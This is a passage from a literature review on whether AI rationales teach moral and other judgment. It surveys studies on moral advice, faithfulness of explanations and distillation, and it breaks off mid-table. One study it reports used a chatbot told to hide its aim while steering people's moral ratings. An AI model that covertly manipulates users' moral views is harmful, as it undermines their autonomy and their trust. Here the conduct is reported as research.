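
The two kinds of advice left people 43 percentage points apart when ChatGPT argued for its answer, and 54 points apart when it didn't. Giving reasons didn't make people more willing to accept the human adviser's advice either. *Justification optional*, the published version, suggests that advice of any kind gives people an easy escape from a dilemma.

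They also suggest that people may take the advice first and rationalize it afterwards. The reader would then be inventing reasons, as the AI may have done, and Cushman's argument that invented reasons can carry information would apply to the reader too, as long as the advice was good.

This experiment has the same difficulty as the laptop one, because the footbridge arguments are familiar. Participants who saw no argument may have immediately thought of the usual one for the advice they got, either that five lives are more than one or that pushing people off bridges is wrong. If so, the written argument was redundant, and we can't infer from the result what people would do with an argument they couldn't have produced themselves.

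### Signs that reasons count

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations did influence people's judgments more when they came with reasoning. Recommendations with reasoning were about as influential as social pressure from other people. Based partly on interviews with participants, the study suggests that philosophical justifications gave them information they could check against their own intuitions. This fits the idea that reasons help when readers would not have thought of them. But interviews are weak evidence about what changed someone's mind, because people judged this badly in the other experiments.

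Disagreement between advisers may also lead people to consider what the advice says. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four studies of AI and human advice, most of which confirm that people use advice to save effort and don't much care who gives it. In the third, participants saw advice from an AI and a human at the same time. They mostly followed the advice when the advisers agreed, but when the advisers disagreed, they went by its content and how helpful it seemed. However, people may find advice helpful because it supports the answer they already prefer.

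In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT argue against people's moral judgments. The 130 participants, 56 aged 19–28 and 74 aged 65–83, judged two trolley dilemmas, the footbridge case and one in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley. They then read aloud a counterargument that challenged their answer from five perspectives. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case.

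General trust in AI did not predict who would reverse their decision, which agrees with the finding about AdviceAI's record. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it. They may have wanted to escape the dilemma, as *Justification optional* suggests, but uncertain people also have more reason to listen to a good argument. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish sensible updating from undue persuasion. They had no group that saw only a contrary verdict, so their results don't show how much the arguments contributed.

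Another way to separate reasons from verdicts is to vary them independently, as the materials for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) do for 18 everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, pairing each of two options with each of two values. For example, in a dilemma that sets fairness to everyone against meeting other people's expectations, one reply would recommend the option that fairness normally supports but justify it as meeting expectations. A reader who cares only about the verdict should treat that reply exactly like the one that recommends the same option because it is fair.

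### Five-minute conversations

All the judgments so far came soon after the advice. Two studies from April 2026 checked whether people still held their new views two weeks later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to make the rating more lenient if it was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

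| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk only (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot had instructions to hide its aim and never to ask for a different rating. It asked about things such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives to make people stricter, and raised motives and pressure to make them more lenient. Because it stated no verdict, people must have either responded to the considerations themselves or guessed its aim. This is some evidence that people don't respond only to recommendations.

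How long the effect lasted is less clear. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing again. The main comparison doesn't correct for this. For the events discussed, it counts a move in the chatbot's direction as positive, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle. For the small-talk events, it counts only increases as positive, so moves towards the middle from above and below cancel out.

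In a supplementary check, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk events by their initial ratings. Neither the high nor the low ratings changed significantly right after the conversation, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings fell without any discussion of the events (p = 0.005). Some of the apparent lasting persuasion towards leniency may therefore be drift, and the claim that the effect grew stronger over time is especially doubtful.

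Participants did not rate any new events at the end. The four small-talk events, which they never discussed, come closest to testing whether the advice carried over to other cases. Their average rating hardly changed, but the chatbot often pushed the same person towards strictness on one event and leniency on another, so there was no general lesson to apply.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings shifted only weakly toward the chatbot's position. The overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was trying to change the immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Even so, someone who came to see why an act was less wrong would often want a lighter punishment for it, and participants showed little sign of this.

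### Chatbots with a moral theory

In the other study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each person a consistent lesson. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one that argued from utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that favors whatever produces the most well-being.

In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged all 20 alone again.

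All the dilemmas involve a harmful act. In ten of them the harm produces the better overall outcome, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it. A method developed by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski turns the answers into two scores:

U = (share of harms rejected when the theories agree) − (share rejected when they disagree)

D = (share rejected when the theories disagree) ÷ (1 − U)

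Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms when the theories agree and five of the ten when they disagree has a utilitarian score U of 0.4 and a deontological score D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. The averages below are on a different scale, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

| | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
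| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly where it was. The study had no group without a chatbot, but repetition alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions. Lyu and colleagues interpret the persistence of these changes as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. Because the dilemmas were the same each time, people might also have remembered some of their earlier answers or wanted to stay consistent with them.

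The second experiment assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never raised, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and legal euthanasia.

The researchers estimated how much of the deontological chatbot's effect on these ratings came through higher deontological scores. This indirect effect reduced willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and agreement with ten of them. The largest indirect effect lowered agreement with abortion freedom by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

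An indirect effect, unlike a simple difference between groups, relies on the assumption that the deontological score itself caused the lower support, and that no other trait, such as a general dislike of change, caused both.

Participants could also have produced this pattern without learning any reasons. Deontology, as the dilemmas present it, rejects the harmful act in all 20 cases. A participant who learned only to answer "no" would have a U of 0 and the highest possible D of 1. The same habit would lead them to reject any new policy, whether it restricted guns or allowed the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot's verdicts varied from case to case, so participants couldn't have picked up such a habit from them, and its effect didn't extend to the policies.

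Lyu and colleagues argue instead that deontological thinking makes people wary of actively endorsing something that might be wrong, whereas people who think about outcomes can disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be. Every policy on the list was new, so the experiment can't separate this caution from a habit of saying no. Including some proposals to keep things as they are would have helped.

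### The same shift, a different lesson

These experiments measure how much people changed their minds, mostly about a case they had just discussed. That can easily differ from how much they learned.

Suppose two sellers are both inclined to take the $300. One reads only that they should keep the agreement, and the other also reads that a better offer does not cancel a promise. Both move ten points towards keeping the agreement, so by the measure that Landes and colleagues used, the reason added nothing. The following month, each agrees to sell a bicycle to a stranger, and then someone else offers more. The second seller can apply the same principle to this sale, but the first has only a verdict about the laptop. So if advice shifts people's judgments by similar amounts with and without reasons, that is weak evidence that the reasons teach nothing.

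A large shift in people's judgments is equally weak evidence that the advice teaches something. In the footbridge experiment, advice moved many people toward whichever answer it favored, and shifts in opposite directions can't both have been improvements.

The advice in these experiments wasn't always suited to teaching either. In the altruistic advice about the laptop, people read that honoring the promise would strengthen their relationship with the uncle, build trust and bring them more joy than the money. This mixed the promise with the family tie, so even a reader who accepted all of it might not know what to do if the promise were to a stranger. Researchers could find out what such a reader had learned only by having them judge new cases without the AI. The policy ratings come closest to this, but Lyu and colleagues had no group that saw only verdicts, and they did not score any answer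 about vaccination or the death penalty as right or wrong.

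## Experiments on whether explanations must be faithful to teach

What a seller has learned about promises is hard to score because people can dispute the right answers. Researchers who study learning from AI therefore tend to choose tasks with checkable answers, such as which of two meals contains more fat, or whether a spot on a lung scan is cancer. None of their tasks is moral, so the results apply to moral teaching only by analogy.

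Logic also limits what such experiments could find. A learner sees the AI's words and verdicts but not its verdict process. Suppose one AI recommends keeping the agreement because of the promise, another does so because of the word "uncle", and both send the seller the same message. If the seller believes the same things about both AIs, they will learn the same thing from either. Faithfulness can therefore affect teaching only indirectly, for instance if faithful rationales tend to contain better reasons or to match the AI's other verdicts more closely. But experiments can show whether people learn from explanations that describe no verdict process, and why some explanations teach better than others.

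### A nutrition quiz with no AI behind it

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each of eight facts, participants answered three questions with different meals: one as a pre-test, one with some kind of help, and one as a post-test without help.

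Some of the help came from a "Meal Assistant" whose answers and explanations the researchers had prepared. Participants believed it was an experimental computer system that was usually right, though its answers were in fact always correct. Its explanations could not have been faithful, because the assistant had no decision process for them to describe.

The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

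learning = (post-test score − pre-test score) ÷ (1 − pre-test score)

Someone who went from half right to two-thirds right would score about 0.33. For people who got worse, the divisor is the pre-test score. Each of three experiments compared one kind of AI help with simple feedback, where participants answered alone and then saw only "Correct" or "Not quite".

| Help from the Meal Assistant | People | Learning with this help | Learning with simple feedback |
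|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while it was available. Only the explanation without a recommendation produced significantly more learning than simple feedback, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants. People who read only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates had no recommendation to copy, so they had to work out which meal that fact favored.

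A verdict does not always stop people from learning from the reasons given with it. In another condition, participants answered alone and then saw whether they were right, along with the same explanation. They scored between 0.320 and 0.354 across the three experiments. Participants who saw the explanation with the Meal Assistant's recommendation after giving their own answer scored 0.121. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may study feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional advice, or may pay more attention to an explanation they attribute to a human expert.

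That further condition also comes close to measuring a teaching effect. There were only two meals to choose from, so "Not quite" revealed the right answer, and people given simple feedback had the verdict without the reason. In the first experiment, adding the reason raised learning from 0.189 to 0.325. The reason was true and relevant, and that was enough for it to teach, at least for the few minutes until the post-test, after which the study didn't test anyone.

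The design may have favored the explanation without a recommendation, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in that condition and to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from that explanation (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

### Explanations fitted to the learner's mistake

A recommendation might do less harm to learning if its explanation addressed the mistake a person was about to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of pilates. A contrastive explanation states that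 many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

The 628 participants answered five questions alone, 14 with help and then five more alone. These are their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five:

| Help on the 14 middle questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
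| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted mistake than from ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), but they did not learn significantly more from ordinary explanations than with no help. The researchers removed people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. That may make those groups look better relative to the group that worked alone, though it shouldn't distort comparisons between kinds of explanation.

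The contrastive explanations partly reflected how the AI decided. A scoring model fitted to an exercise expert's choices made the suggestion on ten of the 14 questions. The researchers used the same model's weights to calculate where the suggested exercise beat the predicted mistake, and GPT-4 turned the result into prose. These reasons were selective, but they described something that had counted in the decision. The ordinary explanations were post-hoc rationales, because GPT-4 knew the suggested exercise, the character's description and the general factors that mattered, but not how those factors had weighed in each case.

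On the other four questions, the researchers made the AI suggest a wrong answer, taken from a model of what ordinary people choose. The contrastive reasons still came from the expert's weights, so they did not describe how the AI reached that suggestion.

On most questions, the explanations that taught best were also the more faithful ones, but faithfulness doesn't seem to be the reason. Contrasts with a random exercise came from the same calculation and were just as faithful, yet they taught hardly more than the ordinary explanations. This suggests that addressing a likely mistake is what helped, although the difference between predicted and random contrasts was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). If so, contrasts with the participant's own answer should have taught best, but they did no better than contrasts with the predicted mistake.

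While participants had the AI's help, they chose correctly only 14% of the time when its suggestion was wrong, compared with 29% for people who faced the same questions alone. How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

### Learning from labeled scans

If people can learn from the AI's verdicts alone, some of what a rationale seems to teach may come from the verdict next to it. The best evidence comes from *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans.

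The trainees attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Afterward, they classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. The researchers knew the right answers from tissue examined after surgery or, for the benign cases, from three years without significant change. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

The AI's full output had a green outline around the nodule (the suspicious spot), the probability that it was malignant, and measurements such as its volume, density and composition. The reduced output had only the outline and the probability.

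| AI output received earlier | Later accuracy without AI | Accuracy of trainees who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full output in the workshop | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Reduced output in the workshop | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Full output on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 77.8% |

Trainees with the reduced output saw no measurements that might explain the probability, but they still became better at judging new scans. He and colleagues compare this to how a computer program learns from labeled examples which features go with which label, without being given the rule.

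Trainees got more than bare labels, because the outline showed them where to look. An expert's circles on photographs had similarly helped researchers find the difference between male and female chicks. In a stricter test, one group would have seen the probability without the outline.

It is also unclear whether the measurements added anything. He and colleagues write that the effect was smaller without them, but by their accuracy figures it was larger, at 4.6 percentage points compared with 3.2 for the full output. The two results come from different trainees and different sets of scans, so they don't establish which effect was larger. The measurements may have helped trainees judge their own accuracy. Trainees who saw the full output in the workshop later had confidence that matched their accuracy better than the control group's did, but those who saw the reduced output showed no such improvement.

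The last row of the table seems to conflict with the nutrition quiz, where a recommendation with an explanation taught no more than simple feedback. But the trainees practiced the same kind of decision on 15 scans, whereas quiz participants had help with each fact only once. All the trainees also had to look at the scan anyway, and the top 3% won a cash prize. They didn't simply copy the AI, since they disagreed with it on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right.

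Someone who saw the laptop AI's verdicts on many different sales, but none of its reasons, would learn to check whether the buyer is an uncle, because the verdicts depend on that. A reader of its rationale would instead learn to check for a promise. The verdicts are therefore a better guide to the AI's actual rule than its rationale is, and people who learn from them pick up that rule whether it is good or bad. In the hospital this was mostly an advantage, because the AI there was mostly right.

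### Help that leaves little behind

Better answers while the AI is present are weak evidence of learning. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), an image classification study, found that explanations considerably improved people's answers while they worked with the AI but did not notably improve what they could do later. The explanations also made people more likely to follow the AI's predictions when those were wrong.

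*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) collects similar results. High-school students who practiced mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practiced without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Management consultants using GPT-4 did better at data science tasks, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

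Trattner's explanation is that people learn mainly from checks they make themselves. For example, someone might read that a sports drink improves the performance of people who don't exercise regularly, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. They might copy the AI's verdict that the evidence is insufficient, or they might check whether the trial tested the kind of people the claim is about. They can use that check again on a claim about a reading app. In the theory, a check strengthens the rule by one unit whether or not the person gets the answer right, while reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit.

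People check less when they trust the AI more. Trattner models their trust as a weighted average of what they have heard about the AI and what they have seen of it:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the weight a person gives the stated reliability, measured in number of verdicts. Suppose someone hears that an AI is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts (κ = 10). After seeing ten correct verdicts in a row, they will put its reliability at (8 + 10) ÷ 20, or 90%, and will check less than at the start.

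This leads to what Trattner calls the "accuracy paradox", in which an AI that is always right may teach people less than one they know to be fallible. In the simulations, people checked 16% of claims with an AI that was always right, 40% with one that was only said to make mistakes, and 57% with one that really made them. The difference should disappear if the task forces people to check, for example by asking which change to the facts would change the right answer. For the laptop, the choices might be that the new offer rises to $310, that the buyer is a cousin instead of an uncle, or that the uncle releases the seller from the agreement. The seller can't get the answer from the verdict "keep the agreement", so they have to apply the point about promises.

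No one has yet tested the theory directly on people. The simulations only show what follows from its assumptions, and one of those is doubtful for beginners, who often learn well just by studying worked examples. The theory also assumes that a correct explanation from an independent source follows every verdict, but a person who gets moral advice from a chatbot usually has only the chatbot's own rationale.

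Still, the idea of a check fits the nutrition results, since people who saw only the explanation had to apply it to the meals themselves. It also suggests that knowing an AI is unfaithful could sometimes help. A seller who knew that the AI's verdicts can depend on a word like "uncle" would have more reason to check its stated rationale against the case.

### How one model learns from another's reasoning

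With machine learners, researchers can change the reasons hundreds of thousands of times while keeping the answers the same. Many of these experiments build on distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" model.

The teacher answers a set of questions and writes out its reasoning. The student receives each question and predicts the teacher's text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first the reasoning and then the answer. When the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the student's internal numbers to make that token more likely. After enough examples, the student can answer a new question after writing out reasoning in a similar style.

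Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used the same kind of training, but with a search algorithm in place of the teacher model. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The algorithm, called A*, keeps a list of squares it might explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where *g* is the distance already traveled from the start to square *n*, and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The researchers had the algorithm print a line whenever it added a square to the list or finished with one. The resulting log is an exact record of how the algorithm found its path, which makes it far more faithful than any rationale from a chatbot.

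They trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths, and another on the same mazes with both the paths and the search logs. For a third model, they shuffled the logs so that each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the log of a search through a different maze.

| Training text | Solved new mazes of the same kind |
|---|---|
| Correct path only | 10.0% |
| Correct path and its own log | 79.9% |
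| Correct path and another maze's log | 83.3% |

The model with shuffled logs did slightly better than the one with faithful logs, although none of the logs it wrote when it found a correct path was valid for the maze it was solving. The researchers also trained separate models on a second type of maze, which can contain loops. On new mazes of that type, the model with shuffled logs had a much larger lead (89.1% against 56.2%).

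So the logs helped a great deal, but not because of what they recorded about the maze, and it's not clear why they did. Writing a long log may give the model more steps of computation before it chooses a path, though the experiment didn't test this. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the logs in a smaller set of mazes, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of shuffled logs approached 100%. They suggest that it matters more for the logs to be consistent than correct.

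Even the model trained on faithful logs didn't reliably depend on them. In a separate test on mazes harder than those in training, about half of its correct paths came after an invalid log.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, another team from the same university (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained existing small models on questions in ordinary language, such as which other employer a man worked for while he was at a certain university. The correct reasoning identified how the two periods overlapped and quoted the relevant line from a list of jobs. The incorrect reasoning gave the wrong kind of overlap and quoted the wrong line, but both were followed by the correct answer.

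They also used real search-engine questions and a set of simple reading puzzles. The figures are the percentages of new questions that each model answered correctly:

| Questions and model | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
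| Search questions, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Search questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Reading puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Reading puzzles, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Correct reasoning did better than incorrect reasoning in four of the seven rows, although incorrect reasoning won by 11 points in the first. Training on the answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the date questions from 6% to 60%. In most rows, the results show only that incorrect reasoning did little harm to a model learning from correct answers, not that the reasoning itself taught the model. Incorrect reasoning gave a large gain over answers alone only for Qwen3-1.7B on the search questions.

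### Reasoning written for someone else's answer

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a report on training a student model with answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, uses post-hoc rationales in the strict sense. Wang first trained a model, the generator, to write reasoning that leads from a given question to a given answer. A second model, the critic, was trained to distinguish this reasoning from genuine reasoning by models in the student's own family, Qwen, and the generator was trained to make the critic misclassify its output. Wang then gave the generator 5,000 of Fable 5's coding answers. The generator had no access to Fable 5's reasoning, so it could only invent a plausible route to each answer.

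Students trained on the invented reasoning scored higher than students trained on Fable 5's own reasoning, with 68.3% against 64.6% on one coding test and 59.5% against 52.4% on another. Wang suspects that students learn more easily from reasoning in a familiar style.

Wang ran the training only once for each version, and scores on the first test fluctuated during training. At one point the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning was ten points ahead. On the second test, the student trained on the invented reasoning led at every checkpoint, so that result is more convincing. Wang didn't train a student on the answers alone, so we can't tell how much either kind of reasoning contributed.

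Not all invented reasoning worked. Using answers from a different teacher, GPT-6.1-SOL, Wang compared the generator with an earlier method of reconstructing reasoning. Students trained on the generator's text scored 59.2% and 60.1% on the two tests, while those trained on the earlier method's text fell to 3.7% and 6.6%. Wang describes the earlier method's reasoning as generic and says it often restated the answer instead of deriving it. Students trained on it increasingly got stuck repeating themselves. Both sets of reasoning were post-hoc and led to the same answers, so the difference in scores must come from how the reasoning was written.

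### Why people may learn differently

A student model can't reject a reason, because the training algorithm pushes it towards every token in the text, whether or not the text makes sense. A person who received a search log for the wrong maze would soon notice and stop reading. When Landes and colleagues gave people absurd reasons for selling a laptop at the higher price, people moved away from the recommendation. Rejecting a bad reason can protect learners, but it can also lead them to reject a good verdict that came with it.

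People also act on the content of the reasons they accept, so wrong reasons can do lasting harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI's written explanations. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task even after they stopped getting the AI's help. In another experiment, involving birds, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy during the task, particularly among non-experts. These explanations were unsound, though, which is different from being unfaithful.

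Reasoning that helps a model learn can also be hard for a person to use. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning. Participants rated DeepSeek R1's long, rambling reasoning lowest, though it usually produced the most accurate student models. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.9 for the short, correct reasoning, which produced some of the least accurate student models.

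Perhaps the most important difference is the number of examples. Suppose a sale has 16 features that might matter, such as a promise, a family tie or a written receipt, but only one does. Suppose the verdicts are correct and the cases vary at random, so that each irrelevant feature has an even chance of fitting any given verdict. After one case, seven or eight of the 15 irrelevant features still fit. After four cases, about one does, and after ten, almost certainly none. A model with half a million examples can find the right feature from the verdicts and ignore the stated reasons. Someone who asks a chatbot about one laptop sale gets a single verdict, which fits "he is your uncle" as well as it fits "you promised". To choose between them, they have to rely on the stated reason or on what they already know about promises.

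## Telling better moral judgment from changed moral judgment

The nutrition quiz and the lung scans had right answers, but ethics has no agreed set of right answers, so a claim that a rationale improved someone's moral judgment needs another standard. A change of mind does not show improvement by itself, even if it lasts two weeks, as it did in the study by Teng and colleagues, because chatbots can move people's moral ratings in opposite directions.

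Agreement with the AI is the easiest standard to apply, but it assumes that the AI's verdicts are right, so an AI that passed on its own prejudice perfectly would count as the ideal teacher. In the laptop case, it also ranks learners backwards. On the three new sales where the promise and the word "uncle" point to opposite answers, a learner who has absorbed the point about promises never agrees with the AI, while one who has picked up the kinship rule agrees all three times.

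### Agreement with experts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and finds that 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. The paper objects to this method because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. Researchers can combine people's answers into a single answer key, but different methods produce different keys, and the combined answers may contradict each other.

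*MoReBench* grades the reasoning in a response, so it doesn't need a single right verdict. Its experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, 23,018 in all, and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response earns points by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones, and its score is the share of the total weight it earns. An AI judge decides which criteria a response meets.

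Suppose two learners write about the laptop, and a scorer uses this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Learner who lists | Learner who reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the agreement | +3 | met | met |
| Mentions what the extra $100 is worth to the seller | +2 | met | not met |
| Mentions the uncle's feelings | +2 | met | not met |
| Explains why one consideration outweighs another | +3 | not met | met |
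| Suggests lying to the uncle | −2 | avoided | avoided |
| Score | | 9 of 12 (75%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The first learner wins by naming every consideration without reaching a decision. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to MoReBench in *Position*, arguing that models can gain points for considerations they never integrate. They also criticize its correction for length, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. An average score of 40 on 500-character answers becomes 80, while 90 on 2,000-character answers becomes 45. This favors short answers that satisfy the rubric without showing much reasoning.

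In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) dispute MoReBench's discouraging results. They asked models to write the rubrics, as the experts had. Rubrics by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' content, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68.2 to 71.9. Zhu and Lazar then checked the experts' criteria against MoReBench's instruction that each should reflect what most good responses would include. They had one model rewrite the 44% that failed and another review the changes. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

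This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter, but the rewritten scores are harder to interpret. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. Small models may reason about these cases nearly as well as large ones, or the more general criteria may no longer separate good reasoning from passable reasoning. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubrics don't test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning behind it. They add that without human scores on the same task, nobody can say whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do.

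A teaching study could avoid that last problem by comparing learners' scores before and after they read a rationale. It would have to keep the rubric fixed, since rewording alone changed scores by 18 points. It would also need to stop learners from gaining points by writing more or by borrowing the AI's phrases.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) shows one way to tell better moral judgment from changed judgment, though someone still has to choose a reference answer to the moral question. It scored people's predictions of that answer from 0 to 5, with 5 for the same side and the same grounds, 3 for the same side with different or missing grounds, and 1 for the opposite side. If the reference answer were "keep the agreement, because you promised", a learner who wrote "keep it, because he's family" would get 3. Fluency earned no points, and predictions could be at most five words longer than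 the reference answer. When three raters tried the scale on 60 simulated predictions, they agreed exactly on 58% and never differed by more than a point.

### Relevant details and irrelevant ones

Most test cases point to the moral issue before anyone starts reasoning, for example by saying that someone "stole" or "lied." Kilov and colleagues tested what happens without this help, scoring five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information would help.

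Six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 cases from earlier studies. Other people then compared the answers two at a time and picked the better one for each ability. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any ability. The second experiment, the one MINT Lab describes, used 12 new cases without morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

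The differences were moderate. The researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of features to a person's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The method gave the humans an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer.

To use this method with learners, researchers could bury the laptop sale in a long message about the rain, the uncle's new job, a dinner where the two settled on $200, and a laptop that gets too hot to touch. Someone who used to overlook the agreement and now picks it out has improved at something a rationale could plausibly teach. But a learner could also pass by marking every detail as relevant, so the scorer would have to subtract points for marking irrelevant details such as the rain. A learner who spotted a real problem that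 the designers missed would then lose points unfairly. And if the scorer counts kinship as relevant, a rationale that only teaches people to look out for relatives will seem to have worked.

Researchers can also change a detail of a case and see whether the verdict changes. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added irrelevant emotional material to the cases it gave models and found that this could shift their judgments by over 30%. The idea came from psychology experiments suggesting that people judge differently when they smell cinnamon rolls or hear background noise. If a case involves an agreement made at a dinner, a good learner should give the same verdict whether the dinner was pleasant or miserable, but a different one if no agreement was made.

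People are harder to test this way than models. A model can start afresh with each version, but a person remembers the last one and may work out what the researchers changed. Researchers can disguise the versions as different stories or give each version to different people, though with the second method researchers learn only how the group responds.

Someone must still decide which details are irrelevant, but this is often easier than deciding the case. People who disagree about whether the seller may take the $300 can agree that the weather is irrelevant.

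### Consistency

A consistency test seems to need no answer key. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of consistency, transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Someone who thinks A is morally worse than B, and B worse than C, should also think A is worse than C. If they don't, no ranking from worst to least bad can fit all their judgments.

The researchers took seven moral values, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. They covered all 21 pairs of values at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option rather than a single answer.

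In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fit the model's choices, in the weak sense that the model gave the higher-ranked violation at least a 50% chance in every pair. Only eight sets passed at a 90% threshold. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning, so models that deliberate first might do better.

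Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking of values, but it matched none of the individual sets. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Chance of judging that | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
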